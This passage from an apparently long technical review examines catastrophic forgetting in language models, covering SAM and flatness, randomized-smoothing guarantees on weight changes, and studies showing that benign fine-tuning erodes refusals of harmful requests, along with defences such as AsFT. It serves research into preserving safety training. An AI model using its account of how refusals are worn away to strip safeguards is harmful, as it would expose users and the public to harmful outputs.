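SAM prevented nearly all of the forgetting on two datasets and more than half on the other. The shorter training doesn't explain this, because models trained with AdamW forgot about as much after one pass as after two. So flattening the loss on the new data may protect old abilities, a question that the experiments with noise during fine-tuning did not settle. But Li and colleagues did not compare models with the same loss on the new data, so the SAM models may have forgotten less because they learned less. They also did not report how flat the SAM models were.

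### Three ways to flatten a model before fine-tuning

Watts, Li and colleagues flattened models during pre-training and then fine-tuned them all with ordinary AdamW. For *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), they pre-trained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens of web text, and carried out about 3,500 fine-tuning runs. They tried three changes to pre-training:

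- SAM, with a climb of length 0.05
- a higher peak learning rate
- a shorter annealing period, the final part of training in which the learning rate falls

The learning rate affects flatness because training can't settle in a minimum that curves too sharply. With curvature h and learning rate η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If η is larger than 2/h, every step overshoots and lands farther from the minimum on the opposite side. The curvature limit is therefore 2,000 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 20,000 at 0.0001. In practice, a network's curvature often rises to this limit and then hovers there, which researchers call the edge of stability. The limit for Adam is different, but it also rises as the learning rate falls.

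To compare how much models forget when they have learned the same amount, Watts and colleagues fine-tuned each model at many learning rates and plotted its loss on the new data against its loss on web text. The best points form a learning-forgetting curve, which shows the least forgetting for each amount of learning.

SAM reduced forgetting most in a 60-million-weight model trained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on StarCoder, a collection of code. When the AdamW and SAM models had the same loss on code, web-text loss had risen by about 0.5 in the AdamW model and 0.1 in the SAM model, or 80% less. SAM's advantage was also large on MusicPile, a collection of text about music, and smallest on Tülu-3, a set of instructions that is probably closer to web text.

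Watts and colleagues found that SAM models forgot less even when compared with models that had the same pre-training loss. They made this comparison because the SAM models usually had the same or slightly higher loss before fine-tuning, so SAM might simply slow training down, leaving the model at an earlier and less fragile stage.

Raising the peak learning rate also reduced forgetting. A peak rate of 0.0003 gave the lowest pre-training loss, but forgetting kept decreasing up to 0.003, the highest rate tested. Similarly, annealing for 20% of training gave the lowest pre-training loss, but annealing for 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best learning-forgetting curve. A developer who chooses these settings by pre-training loss alone will therefore tend to get a model that forgets more.

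Using SAM only during annealing (the last 10% of training) kept much of the benefit and increased computation by about 10% instead of doubling it.

Watts and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the finished models, with a length between 0.9% and 2.5% of the length of each layer's weights. All three changes to pre-training made the models more tolerant of this noise. Noise tolerance and resistance to forgetting therefore improved together, unlike in the dropout models that Chen and colleagues trained alongside GO. Watts and colleagues did not train with noise, so their results support the idea behind GO but don't test the method itself.

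### A test on a larger model

Watts and colleagues then took OLMo-2-1B, a published model that had already learned from 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion. They made one version with AdamW and one with SAM, which scored 43.2 and 42.9 on average across ten benchmarks. They fine-tuned both to about the same loss on each new dataset and measured the drop in the benchmark average. They also rounded the weights to 4 bits without any fine-tuning:

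| Later change | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| MetaMath | 31% |
| StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Tülu-3 | 35% |
| MusicPile | None |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 40% |

It is encouraging that such a short SAM phase made a difference to a heavily trained model. The MusicPile result is surprising, though, because MusicPile was one of the datasets where SAM helped the small models most. The paper is also inconsistent about this result, since one passage describes the SAM model as more robust on all four datasets.

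The result for 4-bit rounding depends heavily on one benchmark. Rounding lowered the AdamW model's GSM8K score from 44.0% to 21.6% and the SAM model's from 42.5% to 35.2%. Across the other nine benchmarks, the average drop from AdamW's starting score was 2.3 points with AdamW and 1.9 with SAM, which is only 17% smaller. With one model for each optimiser, it isn't clear how much of this difference is due to chance.

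### Does the curvature explain the difference?

Watts and colleagues tested the explanation by measuring the curvature of the old loss along the fine-tuning step. With Δ for the change in the weights and H for the Hessian of the web-text loss, this directional curvature is

κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖²,

and the bowl formula from earlier puts the forgetting at about ½‖Δ‖²κ.

For 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on StarCoder, κ rose as pre-training continued, but it stayed lower and rose more slowly in SAM models than in AdamW models. It also fell steadily as the peak learning rate increased. So the models that forgot less were flatter in the direction that fine-tuning took. Watts and colleagues do not compare κ with the mean or largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning behaves more like random noise or a worst-case step.

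They also compared the formula's prediction with the actual rise in loss, and the prediction was usually too high. It was close for models with little pre-training and for low fine-tuning learning rates, but much less accurate for models trained on many tokens, especially with AdamW. SAM had its greatest advantage on those long-trained models. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but we can't use it to determine how much of the 80% reduction comes from lower curvature.

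Watts and colleagues attribute SAM's benefit to flatter directions rather than smaller updates, but they don't report how far the models moved during fine-tuning. According to the formula, forgetting would fall to a fifth if the curvature were a fifth as large or if the distance were divided by about 2.2. Comparing models with the same fine-tuning loss doesn't rule out a shorter distance, because different models may need to move different distances to reach that loss.

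### Rescaling can change sharpness without changing the model

The distance also matters because of the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). A small example shows how it applies to forgetting. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its output for a positive input x is abx. It has learned to output 1 when x = 1, so its loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)².

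Any pair of weights with ab = 1 is a perfect solution. The curvature is b² in the direction of a and a² in the direction of b, so the total is a² + b². Here are two solutions:

| | Balanced | Unbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 0.1 |
| Output for x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total curvature | 2 | 100.01 |
| Average rise in loss, σ = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

The two networks give the same output for every positive input, but the unbalanced one is 50 times as sharp and seems far more fragile under noise.

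If both networks are then fine-tuned to output 1.1 instead, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 moves the balanced network's output to 1.0002 and the unbalanced network's to 1.01. The old loss rises about 2,500 times as much in the unbalanced network, but that network has also moved 50 times as far toward 1.1. The balanced network forgets just as much when it learns as much. With a learning rate of 0.05, its output also reaches 1.01, and its old loss rises by 0.00005, the same as in the unbalanced network.

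The learning-forgetting curve handles this case correctly because it compares models at the same loss on the new data. Comparing them at the same learning rate does not, nor does comparing them at the same tuning distance, as Chen and colleagues did for GO and other methods. To reach an output of 1.01, the balanced network moves 0.0071 and the unbalanced one only 0.001. The balanced network has one-fiftieth of the curvature but moves about seven times as far, and forgetting depends on the square of the distance, so the two effects cancel. A lower κ alone therefore can't show that flatness reduced the forgetting.

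Language models also contain pairs of weight matrices where you can multiply one matrix by a constant and divide the other by it without changing the output. Rescaling many such pairs changes how fast different parts of the model learn relative to each other, and adjusting a single learning rate may not fully compensate. The learning-forgetting curve is therefore a strong but imperfect safeguard.

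One reply to the objection is to measure flatness relative to the size of the weights. The simplest version multiplies the curvature for each weight by the square of that weight. In the example, this gives a²b² + b²a² = 2 for both networks. *Create and Find Flatness* (2023) notes that adaptive sharpness, a related measure, has the same advantage. The noise that Watts and colleagues used has it too, because it is proportional to the length of each layer's weight vector. A 2.5% change in a and b has the same effect on both networks, so the greater noise tolerance of their SAM models can't come from this kind of rescaling.

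A flatness measure that is unaffected by rescaling may still not identify the cause. *A Modern Look at the Relationship Between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko et al., 2023) tested adaptive sharpness on modern networks and found that it did not predict accuracy on new data well. It was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) found cases in which some of the flattest networks generalise badly but methods like SAM still find networks that generalise well, so SAM must be doing something besides flattening.

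These results concern accuracy on new data, with the weights left unchanged after training. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the formula for the resulting damage includes the curvature along the step. Flatness is therefore a more plausible cause of less forgetting than of better generalisation. The doubts about SAM still apply, because a method that does more than flatten could reduce forgetting in some other way.

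### Is it really the learning rate?

Two of the three methods that Watts and colleagues tested change the learning rate, which could affect forgetting in ways unrelated to flatness. The third, SAM, is a useful check because its models used the same learning rates as the AdamW models.

The learning rate complicates their finding that longer pre-training made AdamW models more fragile. They chose the peak rate separately for each amount of training, and for the 60-million-weight models it fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion. In their other experiments, a lower peak rate increased forgetting, so some of the fragility they attribute to more tokens may come from the lower rate.

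Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) report in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that decaying the learning rate during pre-training makes a model sharper, which worsens forgetting. They also find that fine-tuning with large steps produces qualitatively different models from fine-tuning with small steps, even when the fine-tuning loss is the same. This supports comparing models across a range of fine-tuning learning rates, as Watts and colleagues did.

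Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, found the same rise in sharpness in a much larger model. Finding the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian can take hundreds of calculations with second derivatives, so they used a cheaper measure called critical sharpness:

1. Compute the update that the optimiser is about to make.
2. Try the update at different learning rates, doubling or halving the rate until the loss changes from falling to rising.
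3. Narrow the range to find the smallest learning rate that raises the loss, η_c.
4. Calculate the critical sharpness, 2/η_c.

In a bowl-shaped loss with one weight and curvature 100, the loss starts to rise at a learning rate of 0.02, so the critical sharpness is 100. With many weights and gradient descent, the critical sharpness is approximately an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. Measuring it usually takes only five or six forward passes on a batch, with no backward pass beyond the one that produced the update.

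Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness in published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. It fell rapidly at the beginning of training, then kept rising through the rest of pre-training on 4 trillion tokens and a further stage on 50 billion. The learning rate was falling for nearly all of this time, so the rise is what the edge of stability predicts. The rise also shows that increasing sharpness isn't limited to small models. However, one training run can't separate the effect of a lower learning rate from that of more data.

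They adapted the measure to study forgetting. To find the relative critical sharpness, they compute an update on new data and find the learning rate at which it makes the loss on the old data rise. Starting from OLMo-2 7B, they computed updates from different mixtures of mathematics and web text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative sharpness of the web-text loss was about ten times that of the other tasks they measured. With about 70% web text, no single task limited the learning rate much more than the others.

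They compared this prediction with actual training on 1 billion tokens. GSM8K scores improved most with little web text and a high learning rate, a combination that raised the old loss. MMLU scores were highest when the old loss stayed low. The best compromise had about 60% web text, close to the prediction. A developer could therefore use the measure to choose a data mixture without trying every option.

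However, relative critical sharpness combines curvature with slope. If u is the update that training subtracts from the weights, and g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the old loss, it is approximately

uᵀHu / uᵀg.

Suppose the curvature, uᵀHu, stays at 100. If uᵀg falls from 1 to 0.1 because the new data pull the weights in a direction that helps the old task less, relative sharpness rises from 100 to 1,000. Adding web text to the mixture could likewise lower relative sharpness without changing the curvature, by making the update help the old task more. Kalra and colleagues also used the same starting model throughout, so their experiment supports mixing in old data but doesn't test whether a flatter starting model forgets less.

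A stricter test of the flatness explanation would combine models from all three of Watts and colleagues' methods. If only curvature and distance matter, models with the same value of ½‖Δ‖²κ should forget the same amount, whichever method produced them. Their results suggest this won't hold exactly, because the formula overestimates forgetting by more for AdamW models than for SAM models.

### When did the model see the data?

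Forgetting can also depend on when a model first learned something. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages. In one experiment, they trained a model with 135 million weights first on about 10 billion tokens of mostly web text, then on text about music, and finally on text about chemistry. They varied how much of the music data they also mixed into the first stage, from none to all of it.

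In the music stage, every model trained until its loss stopped improving, so all of them ended that stage about equally good at music. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music early on had forgotten less of it.

Some models in this experiment saw the music data more times than others. Feng and colleagues removed that advantage in another version, where every model saw each piece of music text exactly once, in either the first or second stage. Models that saw all of it in the second stage did best immediately after that stage, but models that saw some of it in the first stage retained more after the chemistry training.

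Their explanation uses a simplified linear network and doesn't rely on flatness. In this network, some features of the input appear only in the music data. For an output abx, where x is one of these features and a and b are weights, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. If pre-training never includes music, both weights stay near zero, so their gradients are small and they learn very slowly when music is introduced. The model instead learns music by changing features it shares with other text, and training on chemistry later overwrites them. If pre-training includes some music, a and b grow early. During the chemistry stage x is always zero, so both gradients are zero and the weights don't change.

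In this account, the loss on music could be very steep along a and b without causing forgetting, because fine-tuning never changes them. Early exposure would still lower κ, since κ depends on where the fine-tuning step goes as well as on the shape of the loss. Watts and colleagues acknowledge that κ describes a starting model and its fine-tuning together. A low κ may therefore mean that the model is flatter or that fine-tuning avoids its steep directions.

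Early exposure can't explain SAM's advantage in Watts and colleagues' experiments, because the SAM and AdamW models learned from the same data. Watts and colleagues mostly track the loss of general abilities from pre-training, while Feng and colleagues track a skill that the model learned afterwards. Flatness and early exposure could both reduce forgetting.

Early exposure still helped models with 1 billion weights retain music. It also helped with the Tülu-3 instruction set, but not noticeably with the FLAN instruction set. Ordinary dropout during the second stage improved retention at both model sizes, whether or not the model had seen the data early. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' weaker version of continuous dropout often increased forgetting when they used it in pre-training.

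Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in a published 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, whose pre-training they had not controlled. They fine-tuned its instruction-following version on chemistry and measured how much it forgot on each of 50,000 examples from its earlier instruction training. It forgot less on examples that the pre-trained model had predicted well. Among examples that the instruction-following version predicted equally well, it forgot about a quarter as much on those the pre-trained model had predicted well as on those it had not.

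The starting weights and the fine-tuning were the same for all these examples, so neither the tuning distance nor the learning rate can explain the difference. But each example has its own loss, with its own slope and curvature, so the loss around the same weights can be flat for one example and steep for another. Flatness measured on web text may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a model will keep a skill it learned later.

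## What can be proved about fine-tuning a noise-tolerant model?

Experiments can test only particular datasets and learning rates, but randomized smoothing, a proof technique from image recognition, covers every weight change up to a certain length. If a model scores well on average under Gaussian weight noise, that average can't fall far when the weights move a short distance, even in the worst direction. For Qwen2.5-7B, the distance is only about one-eighteenth of how far the weights moved in the shortest fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues measured. The proof also applies only while the noise is still in the weights.

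### From noisy pictures to noisy weights

Randomized smoothing began as a defence against adversarial examples. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classify each copy, and return the most common label. Suppose there are two possible labels and a share p of the noisy copies get the winning one. They prove that an attacker can't change the result without moving the picture further than

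R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ(1.28) is 0.9, so with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 the attacker must move the picture by at least 0.64. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255.

On ImageNet, one classifier labelled 49% of pictures correctly with a guarantee that no change shorter than 0.5 would alter the label. Training with more noise gave guarantees against larger changes but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

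The proof treats a picture as a list of numbers, so it applies equally to a list of weights. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, used it for federated learning, in which many participants train one model together and some may send poisoned updates. They describe their work as the first to smooth a model's weights instead of its inputs.

In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022), Bansal, Chiang and colleagues came closer to the problem of forgetting. Their watermark is a set of odd answers that an owner trains into a network to identify stolen copies. They trained a ResNet-18 on the watermark with Gaussian weight noise (σ = 1) and proved that its median accuracy on the watermark under noise would be at least 51% after any weight change of length 1. Increasing σ to 1.2 raised this guarantee to 98% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 86.0% to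 84.2%. But even at a low learning rate, fine-tuning moved the weights 2.85 in the first pass through the data, well beyond the guaranteed distance.

Language models produce text instead of labels, so *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to sort the outputs into classes, such as harmful and harmless. Chen and colleagues also use a judge, which gives each answer 0 or 1, so a benchmark score always lies between 0 and 1.

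### Two limits on the damage

Let p be a model's average score under noise before fine-tuning, p′ its average score under the same noise afterwards, and r the tuning distance. Chen and colleagues give two lower limits on p′:

p′ ≥ p − r/(σ√(2π))

p′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

The second limit is never lower than the first, so it gives the better guarantee. For Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, they use p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. At a distance of 0.001, r/σ is 0.33, and the second limit is Φ(1.28 − 0.33) = Φ(0.95) = 0.83. These are the guaranteed scores at several distances:

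| Tuning distance | First limit | Second limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.0038 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | None | 0.02 |

The limits hold for any network, dataset and training method because they depend only on p, r and σ, but they require a score with a minimum and a maximum. The NLL has no maximum, so GO's smaller rise in loss on web text neither confirms the theorem nor follows from it.

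### Why averaging limits the slope

A right-or-wrong score jumps, so its slope has no limit, but its average over noise changes smoothly. The formula behind zeroth-order training gives the slope of this average. If S is the score and u is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, the slope of the average score in a given direction is

E[S(θ + σu) z] / σ,

where z is the component of u in that direction. This expression contains no derivative of S, so the jumps don't matter.

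Since S lies between 0 and 1 and z is a standard Gaussian number, the average of S times z is largest when S is 1 for every positive z and 0 for every negative z. This maximum is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the slope can't exceed 0.4/σ, which is the first limit. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves a version with a constant twice as large, because it replaces S with 1 and z with its absolute value.

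They also prove the result behind the second limit, which uses the value of p. If the average score is 0.9, S can't be 0 for half of the noisy copies. The slope is steepest when S is 0 for the 10% with the lowest z and 1 for the rest, which lowers the maximum to about 0.18/σ. As p approaches 1, the maximum slope approaches zero. The slope may get steeper as the score falls, and adding up the slopes along the path gives the formula with Φ.

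In this steepest case, the model scores perfectly up to a flat boundary in weight space and zero beyond it. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the boundary is 0.0038 from the original weights. Fine-tuning that moves the model straight to the boundary leaves half of its noisy copies on the wrong side, so the average score falls to exactly 0.5. For image classifiers, Cohen and colleagues prove that the noise test alone cannot justify a guarantee over a longer distance, because a classifier with such a boundary would pass the same test. The same applies to weights, so a longer guarantee would need more information about the model.

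### How far does fine-tuning move the weights?

Chen and colleagues measured the distances between several 7-billion-weight models. The last column compares each distance with 0.0038, where the guaranteed score falls to 0.5:

| Change | Distance | Multiple of 0.0038 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ten steps on harmful requests | 0.071 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 820 |
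| Qwen2.5-7B and its pre-trained base | 26 | 6,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its official long-context version | 152 | 40,000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on a DeepSeek model's answers | 359 | 93,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 | 470,000 |

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for any of these runs. Even after the shortest one, the guaranteed score is about 10⁻¹¹¹, which is effectively zero. If σ were 0.03, as the paper's appendix states, rather than 0.003, the guaranteed score would still fall to 0.5 once the weights had moved 0.038, about half as far as they move in the shortest run.

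Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all of these changes fall outside the guaranteed region, whose size they give as 0.01. Even that figure is generous. At that distance, a model with p = 0.9 has a guaranteed score of only 2%, and guaranteeing even 50% would require p = 0.9996.

More testing wouldn't help much. If all 100,000 random trials succeeded, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p would be about 0.99995. The guaranteed score would then fall to 0.5 at a distance of 0.012, about a sixth of the distance covered by the shortest run. Extending the guarantee to 0.071 at the same noise level would require the noisy model to fail less than once in 10¹²³ trials.

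The alternative is a model that tolerates more noise. With p = 0.9, guaranteeing a score of 0.5 would require σ = 0.055 after the shortest run and σ = 2.45 after the longer Alpaca run. Qwen2.5-7B can no longer write working code at σ = 0.006. GO aims to increase this tolerance, but nobody has shown that it can increase it by nearly enough.

### Why being inside the basin is not enough

Chen and colleagues also compare the tuning distances with 251, the length of the noise at σ = 0.003. They conclude that common fine-tuning stays "within the basin", although the DeepSeek-trained model is 359 away. DeepSeek released that model for people to use, so not every model fails beyond 251, but 251 isn't a safe distance either.

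The noise is about 65,000 times as long as the guaranteed distance of 0.0038, almost entirely because of the factor √d, which is about 84,000 for 7 billion weights. The noise has length σ√d, but the guarantee depends on the size of the noise along a single direction, which is about σ.

The cliff shows why the longer distance can't be used. Random noise moves the weights a distance of 251 but crosses the boundary only 10% of the time, whereas fine-tuning straight towards the boundary crosses it after moving them 0.0038.

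The noisy copies also don't cover the distances that most fine-tuning does. The noise has a length of almost exactly 251 in every draw, so the copies all lie in a thin shell around the model, and none is anywhere near 3.14, the distance at which the longer Alpaca run ended.

Real models can be steep in this way, since fine-tuning the small AdamW model on web pages did more damage than noise 200 times as large. Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning avoids the worst directions and so can safely move the weights much further than 0.0038. The theorem doesn't support this claim about how fine-tuning behaves, though it may be true.

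The same gap exists for images but matters less. A 224 × 224 ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, while the guarantees cover changes of length 0.5 to 3. These guarantees are still useful because the attacks they defend against are also tiny. Fine-tuning, however, moves weights much further than the guarantees for weights cover.

### The guarantee covers only the noisy model

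Both limits compare averages over noisy copies, so they don't apply to the clean model that developers normally release. In principle, the clean model could fail every question while the average under noise was nearly perfect, if fine-tuning ended at a bad setting of the weights surrounded by settings that work.

In their watermark experiments, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network for 50 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.0001. Its median accuracy on the watermark was still 100% with noise added to the weights, but its accuracy without noise was 9.4%. They warn that these accuracies can swing widely during training, so 9.4% may be an unusually low reading, but the certificate would not have ruled out an accuracy that low.

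*Position* (2025) describes the same restriction for image classifiers, where the certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it. To get the guarantee, a developer would have to run the language model with noise in its weights. At σ = 0.003, this noise lowers Qwen2.5-7B's coding score by about eight points.

Averaging over many noisy copies for every answer would also take a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues suggest using just one copy, and report that this works about as well in practice. They prove that a single copy's score is unlikely to be far below the average. But their bound on the gap depends on the steepest slope of the unsmoothed score, so it doesn't cover a score that jumps between right and wrong, where the slope isn't finite. Without the theorem, an average of 0.9 guarantees only the much weaker result that at most one copy in five scores below 0.5.

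### Would larger models fit inside the guarantee?

Chen and colleagues expect the gap to close as models grow. Larger models tolerate more noise, which lengthens the guaranteed distance. They also have more weights to adjust, so fine-tuning on each task may move the weights a shorter distance. Eventually, fine-tuning could teach a model new skills without leaving the region where its old skills are guaranteed. Chen and colleagues call this the randomized smoothing regime and acknowledge that current models haven't reached it.

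Noise tolerance seems to grow too slowly with model size to make the guarantee useful. The 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 had a basin nearly twice as wide in σ as the 7-billion-weight one. If that rate continued and tuning distances stayed the same, a model would need about 4 trillion weights for a guaranteed score of 0.5 after the shortest run, and about 17,000 trillion after the longer Alpaca run. An extrapolation from two models is very rough, but the required sizes are so large that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

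The argument therefore depends on tuning distances shrinking as models grow, which Chen and colleagues don't measure. They rely instead on the neural tangent kernel, a theory of infinitely wide networks. It describes "lazy training", in which each weight in a very wide network needs to change so little that the outputs depend almost linearly on the weights.

Widening a network can make fine-tuning move each weight less without strengthening this guarantee. Suppose a network's output is the sum of m weights divided by √m, and each weight has a typical size of 1. Fine-tuning can raise the output by 1 by adding 1/√m to every weight, which is 0.01 with 10,000 weights and 0.001 with a million. In both cases, the total distance r is √(m × 1/m) = 1, and noise with standard deviation σ changes the output by about σ. Widening the network therefore leaves r/σ the same, and the guarantee depends on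 r only through this ratio.

Some networks instead use smaller weights and don't divide by √m. The tuning distance then shrinks to 1/√m, but the same σ changes the output √m times as much. The network tolerates proportionally less noise, so r/σ still doesn't improve.

The derivation in the paper has the same gap. Its upper bound on the tuning distance is proportional to √n/s, where n is the number of fine-tuning examples and s measures how easily small weight changes can alter the outputs. Chen and colleagues state as a result that the tuning distance vanishes as the network gets wider, but the derivation shows this only for the error of the linear approximation.

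There is a more basic obstacle, because the theorem limits improvement as well as damage. If a model's average score on a new task starts at q, then after fine-tuning it can be at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ).

Suppose the old score is 0.9 and the new one is 0.1. At r = σ/3, which is 0.001 for Qwen2.5-7B, the old score is guaranteed to stay above 0.83, but the new score can't exceed 0.17. Raising the new score to 0.9 takes a distance of at least 2.56σ, and at that distance the old score is only guaranteed to stay above 0.1. These bounds are the same for a model of any size.

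If a model does better on the old task than on the new one, the most it can lose on the old task is less than the most it can gain on the new one, as long as fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance. Chen and colleagues argue that this is always true, but it can fail for longer moves. For example, if the model starts at 0.9 on the old task and 0.5 on the new one, moving the weights by 2.56σ could lower the old score by 0.8 but could not raise the new score by as much as 0.5.

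A model could avoid this trade-off if its old score under noise were almost perfect. If that score started at 0.9999, it would still be at least 0.88 after the weights moved by 2.56σ. Such a high score is more plausible for refusing blatant requests than for difficult mathematics. The clean model might also learn more than these limits allow, but the guarantee for its old abilities wouldn't apply to it.

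Researchers could test the scaling argument by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on the same data until they had learned it equally well, then dividing each model's tuning distance by its noise tolerance. For Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, this ratio is about 80 at the lower learning rate and 1,000 at the higher one. It would have to fall to about 3 or less for the theorem to guarantee any protection, even for a model that scores nearly perfectly under noise.

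## Does noise tolerance protect safety training?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model pre-trained with GO still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Gaussian weight noise made the removed knowledge harder to bring back, but SAM worked better. Researchers have had more success preserving refusals by controlling the fine-tuning itself.

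### How harmless data weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can undo this even when the new data are harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on public instruction datasets for one pass through the data. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. These are the shares of answers with the most harmful rating:

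| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| | LLaVA-Instruct (pictures and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the number of Llama-2 answers with the worst rating rose from 1 to 53. Chen and colleagues attribute a rise from 5.5% to 31.8% to Llama-2, but those figures are for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

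Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2, so careless training doesn't explain why the model became less safe. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made it even less safe. More passes through the data did not always increase harmfulness, probably because overfitting also made the model worse at answering harmful requests. A harmfulness rate can therefore be low because the model is too damaged to answer, even if it no longer refuses.

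Fine-tuning on harmless data consistently weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than refusals in other categories. A noise test that reports only an average refusal score could therefore miss a category that is about to fail.

### Does staying close to the original weights help?

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), Kwak, Alssum and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of this damage. They fine-tuned Llama models on the instruction datasets Dolly, Alpaca and ORCA. Choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% without hurting performance on the new tasks. They measured safety by matching keywords, so these figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's ratings. Some of the damage also remained, unless the original models already gave unsafe answers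 about 5% of the time.

This result fits the idea that refusals survive if the weights stay close to where they started. In the two Alpaca runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the lower learning rate cut the tuning distance from 3.14 to 0.25. If both runs had gone in the same direction from a minimum of the refusal loss, the shorter one would have done about 1/160 as much damage. Nobody has tested that prediction by measuring distance and refusals in the same set of runs.

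Kwak and colleagues also propose an exponential moving average of the weights, in which the most recent steps count most. In its usual form, each step updates the average as

average ← β × average + (1 − β) × current weights.

Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights in a straight line at a constant pace for 500 steps, and β is 0.99. The average ends about 98 steps behind, so it is 20% closer to the original model. This reduces the damage by about a third, according to the bowl formula. Averaging also cancels some of the random movement between batches. Kwak and colleagues report that their method did better than existing defences that need extra safety data.

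Their explanation suggests a much easier remedy than GO. A developer can change the learning rate in an afternoon but would have to repeat pre-training to use GO. A safety test of GO should therefore compare it with an ordinary model whose fine-tuning is well tuned, since an advantage over a badly tuned run might disappear once that run is tuned properly.

### Does fine-tuning drift towards harm?

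Distance can't be the whole explanation if harmless data push the weights in a harmful direction. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* proposes that they do. In *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025), the argument starts from an update ΔW that would make the model more harmful. If

L_useful(W + ΔW) < L_useful(W),

then the same update also lowers the loss on the useful task, and ordinary training will tend to follow it. The proposed defence adds adjustable probes to the model and sets them so that moving along ΔW raises the useful loss as much as possible. Fine-tuning then has less reason to go that way.

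A random step barely moves the weights along any one harmful direction, but fine-tuning could move them steadily along such a direction while improving the model at its task. This would undermine the conjecture that benign fine-tuning does no more harm than random noise.

Even a slight tendency for harmless fine-tuning to move the weights in the harmful direction would matter. If the longer Alpaca run was at an angle of 88.7 degrees to the ten-step harmful run, which is almost perpendicular, it still moved the weights 0.071 in the harmful direction, as far as the harmful run did.

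### Restricting the direction of the update

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, restrict how fine-tuning can change a model's weights. They subtract the weights of the unaligned base model from those of the safety-trained chat model and call the difference the alignment direction. In their plots, a model stayed safe when its weights moved far along this direction, but soon stopped refusing harmful requests when they moved along directions taken from harmful fine-tuning. They describe the safe region as a narrow basin.

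AsFT splits each update into a part along the alignment direction and a part perpendicular to it, then adds a penalty on the perpendicular part:

loss = task loss + λ × length of the perpendicular part.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA to sort news stories by topic, using 1,000 examples and replacing some of them with harmful ones. They compared AsFT with several defences, including Lisa, which limits how far the weights drift, and Safe LoRA, which projects the finished update onto safer directions. These are the percentages of unsafe answers to new harmful requests, with task accuracy averaged over five levels of harmful data:

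| Method | No harmful data | 5% harmful | 20% harmful | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
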